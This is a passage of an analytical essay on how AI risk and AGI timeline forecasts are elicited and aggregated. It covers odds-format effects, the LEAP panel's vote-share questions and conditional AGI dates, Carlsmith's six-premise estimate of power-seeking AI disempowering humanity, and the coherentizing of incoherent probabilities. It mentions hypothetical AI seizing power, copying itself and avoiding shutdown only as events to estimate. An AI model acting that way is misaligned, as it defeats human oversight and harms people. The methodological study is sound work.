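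The question format may also affect superforecasters and experts, but as of September 2024 Karger's team had not tried the odds format on either group. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would end up near 1 in 300,000, and their well-known disagreement about AI would disappear.

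The dispute resurfaced in November 2025, when *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cited the 750,000-fold change as proof that wording can bias a survey. One of the panel's researchers replied that this was a problem of measuring low probabilities, not the usual effect of phrasing, and said that the panel was running its own tests of framing. The reply is a reasonable defense of the panel, which mostly asks about more likely events. It is a weaker defense of ESPAI, because nobody knows in advance whether the probability of extinction is low.

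ESPAI could test the effects of answer format and examples with its existing sample. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general wording, enough for four random groups of about 330. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see examples. Until someone runs such a test on AI researchers, averaging the two formats would be of little use, since the plain average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%, half the first answer.

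## Panel shares and conditional dates in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A survey report can mislead readers even if every respondent is coherent, because it can present answers as if they answered a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this twice with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey it began in June 2025. It asked what share of the panel would later vote for a scenario, then published the answers as the scenario's probability. In 2026 it put 2050 in a heading as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), although panelists gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

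### The panel

ESPAI draws a new sample for each edition, while LEAP surveys the same people about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also take part. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public earn $8 per survey.

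Each wave has five or six questions. Depending on the question, panelists give the probability of an event, a single best guess, or the values that an outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their answers in writing, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, about three times as long as ESPAI takes. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, so every question needs an answer that somebody can eventually check. Where public data won't provide one, the institute uses the panel's own later opinion.

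The institute invited people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than a random sample of AI researchers, and some kinds of people accepted more often than others. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, while employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, the results barely changed.

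Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers look for incoherence in each person's answers across questions and months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which summarizes the eighth wave, reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both that wave and the first. But the published figures are mostly averages and medians, so outsiders can only compare groups.

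### A share of votes reported as a chance

The first wave described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the moderate scenario, it is a collaborator that can do almost any freelance software job of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every freelance software engineer. Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

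In the original report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. But the experts had predicted the share of votes each scenario would get, which is generally not the probability that the scenario will happen.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, rapid progress or not, and an invented panelist, Dina, gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If progress is rapid, she thinks 90% of panelists will say it was, and if it isn't, she thinks 10% will still say it was. The share she should expect is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Dina should answer 26%, even though her probability of rapid progress is 20% and she thinks the actual share will be either 90% or 10%.

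More generally, let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share who will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so *p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). The published 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI, depending on how much a respondent trusts the panel:

| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
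|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

In the first row, the panel is unanimous and right, so the published number equals the probability. Errors by the panel usually pull the expected share toward the middle, which makes an unlikely scenario look more likely than respondents believe it is. The last row is an exception because its panelists are much more likely to miss rapid progress than to report it when it hasn't happened.

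*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* uses an election to show that a predicted share is different from a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be much higher than 55%. The critique also imagines a survey asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might reasonably answer 100%.

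That answer is right if the question is about the most likely share. If it is about the average share over all possible futures, the right answer is 51%, which is also the probability of an eruption. The LEAP question didn't specify which, but the scoring rule makes the average the right answer, because the institute penalizes squared error and the average minimizes the expected squared error. If the institute penalized absolute error instead, Dina should answer 10% rather than 26%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a survey, especially after reading more than two pages of scenarios.

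There is some direct evidence that the question was confusing. One forecaster on the panel, who also worked for the institute but had not helped design the survey, took the figures to be the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. The forecaster later conceded that the question was probably too confusing to be useful. Misreading also affected another LEAP question, about AI tutoring in schools, so badly that Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

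### What a later vote can settle

In reply to the critique, Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, said the institute chose the voting format on purpose, because no official statistic will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid" and reasonable people may disagree. A vote produces a result that the institute can score, so it can reward panelists for answering truthfully. Murphy also expects a group to judge better than its typical member. Ezra Karger adds that under this format, an expert who would call progress rapid whatever happened must still predict what other experts will think.

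These are good reasons to let a panel decide the outcome, but they don't turn a share of its votes into a probability. The institute could have asked for the chance that "rapid" will get more votes than either other scenario. The vote would settle that question just as well, and the answer would be a probability. A second question could ask panelists for their own view, though nobody could score it. Without that second question, readers can't separate what people expect of AI from what they expect of the panel.

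The institute accepted the main point. Murphy first agreed to say that a scenario need only be the best match of the three. By December 2, 2025, the institute had also changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction does little to weaken the report's broader finding that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do, since other questions support it too.

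The next survey to use the scenarios had a better question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI professionals for the probability that an expert panel would choose each scenario most often. They told respondents to allow for uncertainty about both AI and the panel. The average economist gave 14% to rapid progress and 47% to moderate progress. Karger and colleagues report the sum, 61.4%, as the probability of moderate or rapid progress. This time the sum is a probability, but strictly it is the probability that the panel would choose one of those two scenarios most often.

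LEAP used the scenarios again in February 2026, in a shortened version of the same survey. The median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, and the middle half gave it between 10% and 30%, the same figures as for the 2025 question about shares. The February wave probably used the new wording. If it did, the answers should have fallen unless the experts had become more optimistic about AI in the meantime, because a 20% share corresponds to a probability of only 12.5% for someone who trusts the panel as much as Dina does.

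One possible explanation is that many panelists ignored the details both times and stated how likely they thought rapid progress was. If so, the original report was more accurate than its wording justified, because respondents and authors had made the same mistake. Panelists may also have remembered their earlier numbers. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' separate sample gave 10%, against 20% for the median economist in LEAP, so the agreement between the two LEAP waves doesn't show that the wording is harmless.

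The distinction matters more now that the Forecasting Research Institute builds other forecasts on the scenarios. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave, in which panelists estimated many risks under specific scenarios. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on the benefits of rapid progress. To turn conditional forecasts into an overall one, readers have to weight them by the scenarios' probabilities. If some risk were 10% with rapid progress and 1% without it, giving rapid progress a weight of 23% would make the overall risk 3.1%, and a weight of 16% would make it 2.4%.

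### A slow scenario that was already ambitious

The critique's author first objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress, a problem that would remain even if the question had asked for probabilities. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can unload the dishwasher in some modern homes. The author considers this close to AGI and wanted a scenario in which progress more or less stops. Calling this scenario "slow" might lead respondents to treat it as the least progress they should expect.

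Murphy answered that a panelist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose "slow" as the best match. Some respondents, however, said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that respondents can't have found the slow scenario very ambitious, or they would have given it more than 28%. The critique's author replied that nobody can measure a framing effect from the answers to a single version of a question. That is correct, and it applies to claims of a large effect as well as a small one.

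The "best match" rule deals with the logical problem by making the three scenarios cover every possible future, with stagnation counted as slow. But it also makes the results easy to misread. The 28% for "slow" includes every future that falls short of that scenario's description, so it doesn't measure how many respondents expect robots that unload dishwashers.

An answer from the eighth wave suggests that panelists didn't judge the scenarios by every detail in their descriptions. The institute asked about a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. In February, the median answers for the moderate and rapid scenarios had added up to about 70%, and in both, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs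 of up to five days. Taken literally, these answers imply that the harder achievement is more likely than the easier one.

The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because benchmark tasks differ from freelance jobs and a world can match the moderate scenario best without meeting its software condition. But a 20-point gap in the wrong direction suggests that some panelists chose "moderate" because the word suited their general outlook. The concern in the critique about labels and descriptions therefore seems reasonable, though this comparison doesn't show that the slow scenario in particular shifted the answers.

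The institute doesn't appear to have published results yet from the framing tests LEAP was running in November 2025. A useful test would give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If respondents are coherent, the old slow scenario and the new one should together get as much as "slow" gets from the other half. Another group could read the original descriptions without the words "slow", "moderate" and "rapid".

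### AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about AGI in two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this happens, they gave the year. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

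The median expert gave an 80% probability for the first step. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% for the first step, and their median year for the second was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in its text but omits it from the heading above, which gives 2050 as the median forecast. Many readers will take this to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

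The experts' answers imply a lower chance, since they give a 20% probability to there being no agreed AGI before 2100. To get the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

| AGI by | Chance if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of 2057 or 2058. A smooth curve would give a slightly earlier date, because the conditional chance rises more slowly after 2050 than before.

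The overall date depends a good deal on the first answer, the chance of AGI before 2100. With the same conditional dates, a 90% chance would give an overall date of about 2053, and a 70% chance would give about 2063. At exactly 50%, the overall chance wouldn't reach one half until the end of the century. The conditional median stays at 2050 in all these cases, and would stay there even if respondents thought AGI would probably never come. The date to compare with ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI is about 2057, because ESPAI's aggregate already includes respondents' doubts that the milestone will be reached.

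#### Medians from different people

The conversion treats the medians as the answers of one person, which they may not be. Consider three invented panelists:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Dina | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Eli | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 27%. If Carl and Eli swapped their answers in the second column, their overall chances would be 90% and 6%, and the median would be 40%. Multiplying the medians works when people who are more confident that AGI will come also expect it sooner. That pattern seems plausible, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

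A researcher with the individual answers could avoid the problem by fitting a curve to each panelist's three dates, multiplying it by that panelist's probability of AGI before 2100, and averaging the results for each year. The year in which the average crosses 50% would be comparable to ESPAI's headline date. This method also gives less weight to the dates of panelists who doubt that AGI will come, whereas the published median of conditional dates counts someone who gives AGI a 5% chance as much as someone who is certain of it.

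In a footnote, the institute describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Panelists may also have allowed for a delay between the arrival of AGI and most of the panel acknowledging it. Both would make the date later than one given for AGI under the main definition.

### Rapid progress before AGI?

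In the same wave, the institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its summary doesn't give the dates, which would make a good test of coherence. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people on most cognitive and physical tasks for no more than a human salary. LEAP's definition of AGI involves no physical work and allows AGI to cost five times as much as a person. If the rapid scenario came about, most panelists would probably agree that AGI exists, so coherent respondents should expect the rapid scenario at about the same time as AGI or later.

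The earlier answers don't fit this order. In February 2026, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a panel would choose the rapid scenario for the end of 2030. In the spring answers, the overall chance of AGI didn't reach 20% until 2039. A straight line from zero in 2026 to 20% in 2039 puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 7%. That chance could be 20% only if all of the probability before 2039 fell in the first five years.

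The "best match" rule may explain part of the gap. A world somewhat closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one would count as rapid, even if AI still fell well short of AGI. The rapid scenario could win with 40% of the votes, while more than half the panel must agree that AGI has been reached. The two waves also had somewhat different respondents, and the calculation again multiplies medians. If the unpublished dates refer to a world that fully meets the description, they should be later than the February answers imply. If they are still earlier than the dates for AGI, the same people answered both questions, so the institute can check how many panelists put the two milestones in the wrong order.

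## Direct estimates of catastrophe and estimates multiplied from steps

Turning LEAP's conditional dates into an overall forecast meant multiplying two numbers. The best-known step-by-step estimate of AI catastrophe multiplies six. The forecaster splits the catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The product is the chance that events follow that whole path. A catastrophe could also come about in some other way, so for a coherent forecaster:

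direct estimate = product of the steps + probability of other routes

A forecaster's direct estimate of catastrophe is incoherent if it is lower than the product of their estimates for the steps, or if it is higher and they don't think other routes to catastrophe make up the difference.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seize power from humanity and so destroy its long-term potential. The argument concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

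Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked for outside reviews of the report. It also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, who gave their final answers in May 2023. Of the twelve other reviewers, nine gave a number for every premise.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
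|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 65% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
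| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| **Product of the column** | 5.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| **Stated total** | about 5% | 3.5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. The last premise is partly an ethical question, since it depends on how bad a future run by AI would be.

Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, which makes the total 6% or 7%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new numbers for the premises. The original central estimate had varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on Carlsmith's mood, so the new figure is above that range.

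### Did the reviewers' totals match their products?

| Reviewer | Product of six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

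Eight of the nine totals are so close to the products that the reviewers probably got them by multiplying. Those eight totals are therefore weak evidence of whether direct estimates would have matched the products.

Kokotajlo's total is 21 points above the product, which is coherent only if other routes to catastrophe account for the difference. Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, and a power-seeking catastrophe is unlikely without them. That leaves about 33% for futures in which APS systems are feasible but some later premise fails, and nearly two-thirds of those would have to end in catastrophe anyway. More likely, Kokotajlo, whose review objected to multiplying many steps, trusted the total more than the six answers.

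On separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is compatible with their 1% for 2070 because it covers another 130 years. Their 80% for APS systems is also compatible with their 40% for AGI, since an APS system needs to excel only at some tasks, though a factor of two is a large gap for that difference to explain.

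### Multiplying medians

The nine reviewers' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their nine products is 3.5%. Most reviewers gave at least one premise a low probability, which is enough to make the product small. The anonymous engineer was above the median on three premises but gave only 10% to the one about trillion-dollar damage, for a product of 2.3%. Taking the median of each premise discards that 10%, along with Garfinkel's 15% for the third premise and Aschenbrenner's 20% for the fifth. The result is a set of probabilities that fits someone with no strong doubts about any premise, and few of the reviewers fit that description.

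Multiplying the mean answers to the six premises gives 5.6%, which understates the 11.2% mean of the nine individual products. Reviewers who found one premise likely tended to find the others likely too, and the high products of Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the mean.

A product of medians can also be too low. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions with 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each question is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Something similar may explain why the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2% while their median total is 1%. Or they may have given totals higher than their own products. We can't tell which from the medians, so neither gap in the table shows that anybody was incoherent.

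### Do steps push the total down?

Carlsmith lists three ways a chain of premises might mislead. People may not fully assume the earlier premises are true when they judge later ones, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Critics call the combined effect the multiple-stage fallacy.

The first problem can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that making AI safe is hard. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, making AI safe is probably hard, so the next step is more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 68% and 76%, and their product is 26%.

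Reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the product more as the number of steps grows. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get a product above about 51% with three steps or 26% with six. Small errors also compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five numbers by a ninth, so that 65% becomes 72% and 40% becomes 44%, increases the product from 5.1% to 8.7%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". Soares used three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. The difference comes mainly from Soares expecting AI sooner and expecting society to respond badly to warnings, rather than from the shorter list. Soares also objects to the structure, and would instead list the things that have to go right for humanity to survive. If there were five,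 each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival would be 33%. Any tendency for multiplied estimates to come out too low would then raise the estimated risk instead of lowering it.

Carlsmith replies that using very few premises, or none, "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too". A person asked only for an overall probability may picture one vivid story and overlook how many separate things it requires. Forecasters made this kind of mistake when they rated an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone. Carlsmith also points out that a bias in one method doesn't make the alternative better.

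As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The result should be at least 5.1%, the product of the original six premises, because every future that meets all six also meets these three. The half-point violation is trivial, and Carlsmith rounds both products to 5%. Carlsmith deliberately made the two answers consistent, so their closeness doesn't show that the number of steps is unimportant. Another version states the premises positively, as reasons why things will be fine. It doesn't answer Soares's objection, because the failure of a single step toward catastrophe is still enough for safety.

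Better evidence would come from people who made a direct estimate first and multiplied later. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one such case. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, debate for eight weeks. One skeptic, who had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.2%, then answered Carlsmith's questions and got a product about a hundred times smaller. The skeptic admitted to having "been hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, but lowered the direct estimate only to 0.1%.

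This participant thought their own direct estimate was too high, whereas Kokotajlo distrusted the estimate multiplied from steps. A gap between the two estimates is therefore a reason to look for its cause before averaging them. To find out how much the number of steps matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to give a direct estimate or to estimate three or six steps, and ask everyone about other routes to catastrophe.

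### Warning signs and total probability

The same study lets readers check whether answers follow the law of total probability, under which the overall risk is a weighted average of the risks with and without some event. The events in the study were possible warning signs, such as evidence by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Stella (all participants have aliases) gave a 52% chance that in some year before 2070 world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Stella put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if that happens and 19.8% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.5% + 9.5%, or 10%. Growth lowers Stella's estimate because the growth question excludes output from AI outside human control, so such growth would suggest that people can control powerful AI.

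The 19.8% is oddly precise because Stella never gave it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the overall risk, the chance of the sign, and the risk if the sign appears, then calculated the risk if it doesn't. The weighted average of the two conditional risks therefore always equals the overall risk, and the only remaining check is whether the calculated risk is a possible probability. It is negative if the chance of the sign, multiplied by the risk given the sign, exceeds the overall risk.

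When a participant's forecasts were incoherent, the researchers asked for a revision. Six of the 647 sets of forecasts stayed incoherent, and the researchers dropped them. They also dropped seven sets implying that the risk without the sign was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but implausible. Rosenberg and colleagues consider these 13 sets, 2% of the total, consistent with competent people making a few honest mistakes.

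The result is less impressive than it looks, because the 2% leaves out every mistake that participants corrected when asked, and because the test is easy. Three numbers picked at random between 0% and 100% would pass it three times out of four. A participant who puts the overall risk at 25% will pass on any sign with a chance of 25% or less, even if they think the sign makes catastrophe certain.

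The test is harder for skeptics to pass. Kim put the overall risk at 0.02% and the chance of the self-copying evidence at 0.1%, but would raise the risk to 5% if that evidence appeared. Futures with the evidence therefore contribute 0.005 percentage points (0.1% × 5%), a quarter of Kim's total, so the answers are coherent. They would be incoherent if Kim had put the chance of the evidence above 0.4%, because those futures alone would then contribute more than the total.

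Another skeptic found a mistake in their own forecast by similar reasoning. This participant thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and expected any change to be upward. A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so this one was too low. The participant raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

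Anyone repeating the check needs to match the forecasts by date, because comparing one week's conditional forecast with another week's overall risk could make a coherent person look incoherent. Participants changed their minds during the study, so the data file in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package lists an overall risk beside each pair of answers about a sign.

#### A tree drawn from averages

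In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 24 people to write 75 questions about warning signs. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. A conditional tree is a diagram of how much each sign would raise or lower the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The survey software applied the same coherence test and prompted people to revise answers that failed.

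Even if everyone passes, the published tree may not. Different experts answered different questions, so McCaslin and colleagues took the whole group's average risk of 17% and multiplied it by the average factor by which each sign changed people's estimates. Two invented experts show what can go wrong:

| | Chance of the sign | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
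| Fay | 10% | 93.5% | 8.5% | 17% |
| Gil | 50% | 18.7% | 15.3% | 17% |
| Averages | 30% | 56.1% | 11.9% | 17% |

Fay and Gil are both coherent, but in the last row the weighted average is 0.3 × 56.1% + 0.7 × 11.9%, or about 25%, which doesn't match the 17%. Fay considers the sign unlikely but expects a huge change if it appears, and the averages combine that change with Gil's higher chance of the sign. A mismatch like this in a published tree therefore doesn't show that any expert made a mistake.

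In a full test, forecasters have to estimate the risk without the sign directly, instead of having it calculated. McCaslin and colleagues came closer to this when they asked superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four signs appearing or not. The forecasting website Metaculus hosts a public version of the questions, *Conditional Trees* (2024). In its four conditional pairs, users forecast extinction both with and without a sign. Together with the forecasts for the sign and for extinction overall, these supply every number in the law of total probability. The test would be cleanest for users who answered all the questions at about the same time, since otherwise a mismatch could come from different people answering or from newer information.

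## How incoherent probabilities are made coherent

When participants in the study of warning signs gave incoherent forecasts, the researchers could ask them to revise. That isn't possible once a survey is finished, so coherent numbers have to be calculated from the original answers. The standard method, coherentizing, replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. This reduces the total error across a set of answers whatever happens, but it can increase the error in the one answer readers care about.

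### The nearest coherent set

The method comes from Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, who had in mind a panel of experts judging different but related events. Under their coherent approximation principle, an analyst takes the stated probabilities q₁ to qₙ and looks for the coherent probabilities p₁ to pₙ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

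The incoherence score is the square root of the smallest possible sum. It is zero for coherent answers and grows with the size of the contradictions. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) use it in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to decide how much weight to give each respondent.

Suppose an invented respondent, Hugo, gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 60% within 40. His first two answers break the rule about deadlines. There are several ways to repair them:

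| | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 30% | 20% | 60% | |
| Lower the 10-year answer | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.010 |
| Raise the 20-year answer | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0.010 |
| Move both halfway | 25% | 25% | 60% | 0.005 |

Moving both probabilities halfway is the smallest change, because one large change adds more to the sum of squares than two changes half its size. The 60% stays the same because it doesn't conflict with anything. Hugo's incoherence score is √0.005, or about 0.071.

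If his last answer had been 22%, averaging the first two would have left both at 25%, still above the last, so all three would have become 24%. An analyst can also approach 24% by averaging one out-of-order pair at a time. The answers go from 30, 20 and 22 to 25, 25 and 22, then to 25, 23.5 and 23.5, and keep moving toward 24. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, use this method for large panels, where finding the exact solution can take impractically long. Their program processed 1,598 forecasts about the stock market in about ten seconds, while an earlier one needed hours.

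The same principle applies to answers that must add up to 100%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018) shows that minimizing squared distance then adds the same amount to every answer. If someone's probabilities for five long-run outcomes of HLMI add up to only 90%, each increases by two percentage points.

Rules that multiply probabilities are harder to handle. The coherent answers then form a curved region, so the nearest coherent answer may not be unique, and the guarantee described below no longer applies. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the chance of catastrophe *given* HLMI with the chance that HLMI arrives *and* leads to catastrophe, because the rules then involve only sums and comparisons.

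Even in simple cases, the nearest coherent answers can be odd. Hugo's corrected forecast is 25% for both 10 and 20 years, which gives the milestone no chance of arriving in the second decade. He almost certainly doesn't believe that. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, so the corrected answers are only barely coherent.

### A lower total error, whatever happens

To compare the two sets of answers, we need to score them once the outcome is known. With squared error, a forecaster who gave an event a probability of p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 60% and says so expects a penalty of 0.24, and would expect 0.2425 after saying 65%. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because the same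 person would expect a penalty of 0.48 after saying 60% and 0.47 after saying 65%.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any finite list of events and any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set that has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent set can be improved on in this way. When the penalty is squared error, the coherent set nearest to the incoherent one by squared distance is one such replacement.

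We can check this for Hugo, because there are only four possible outcomes:

| Milestone arrives | Total penalty, stated answers | Total penalty, corrected answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 1.290 | 1.285 | 0.005 |
| Between 10 and 20 years | 0.890 | 0.785 | 0.105 |
| Between 20 and 40 years | 0.290 | 0.285 | 0.005 |
| Later or never | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.005 |

The corrected answers do better than the stated answers in every case. Their advantage is largest if the milestone arrives in the second decade. They give that decade zero probability, but the stated answers in effect give it a probability of minus 10%, because they fall from 30% to 20%.

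This follows from geometry if we treat any three answers as a point in a cube, with one axis for each question. Only four corners of the cube are possible outcomes. If the milestone arrives in the second decade, for example, the right answers are 0%, 100% and 100%. The coherent answers are the weighted averages of those four corners, which form a solid with flat sides. Hugo's stated answers lie just outside it, and his corrected answers are the nearest point on its surface. The line from that point to the stated answers and the line from it to any of the four corners meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the stated answers to the truth therefore exceeds the squared distance from the corrected answers to the truth by at least the square of the incoherence score.

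That square is 0.005 here, equal to the reduction in three of the four rows. The guaranteed benefit is therefore small unless the contradiction is large. If the milestone arrives within ten years, correcting Hugo's answers lowers his penalty by 0.4%. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the corresponding minimum for other proper scoring rules.

#### One answer can get worse

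The guarantee applies only to the total penalty. If the milestone arrives within 10 years, Hugo's 20-year penalty falls from 0.6400 to 0.5625, but his 10-year penalty rises from 0.4900 to 0.5625. In that case, a reader who wanted only the 10-year forecast would have been better off with Hugo's original answer.

This matters for surveys because most readers take away a single number. Suppose two random groups give the same event 50% and 30%, like the median answers about HLMI within 20 years in the two formats. The nearest coherent answer for both is 40%. If the event happens, the penalties for 50% and 30% are 0.25 and 0.49, an average of 0.37, while the penalty for 40% is 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.17 and the penalty for 40% is 0.16. Either way, the corrected answer gives a lower expected penalty than choosing a format by coin toss, but only by 0.01. Anyone with a good reason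 to trust one format may do better by using it alone.

#### How much it helped real forecasters

The theorem gives a minimum improvement, and the actual improvement can be larger. In their work on fast algorithms, Predd and colleagues used five sets of forecasts whose outcomes were known. Each person judged 34 events, including 24 combinations such as one stock rising while another didn't. The numbers below are average squared errors per forecast.

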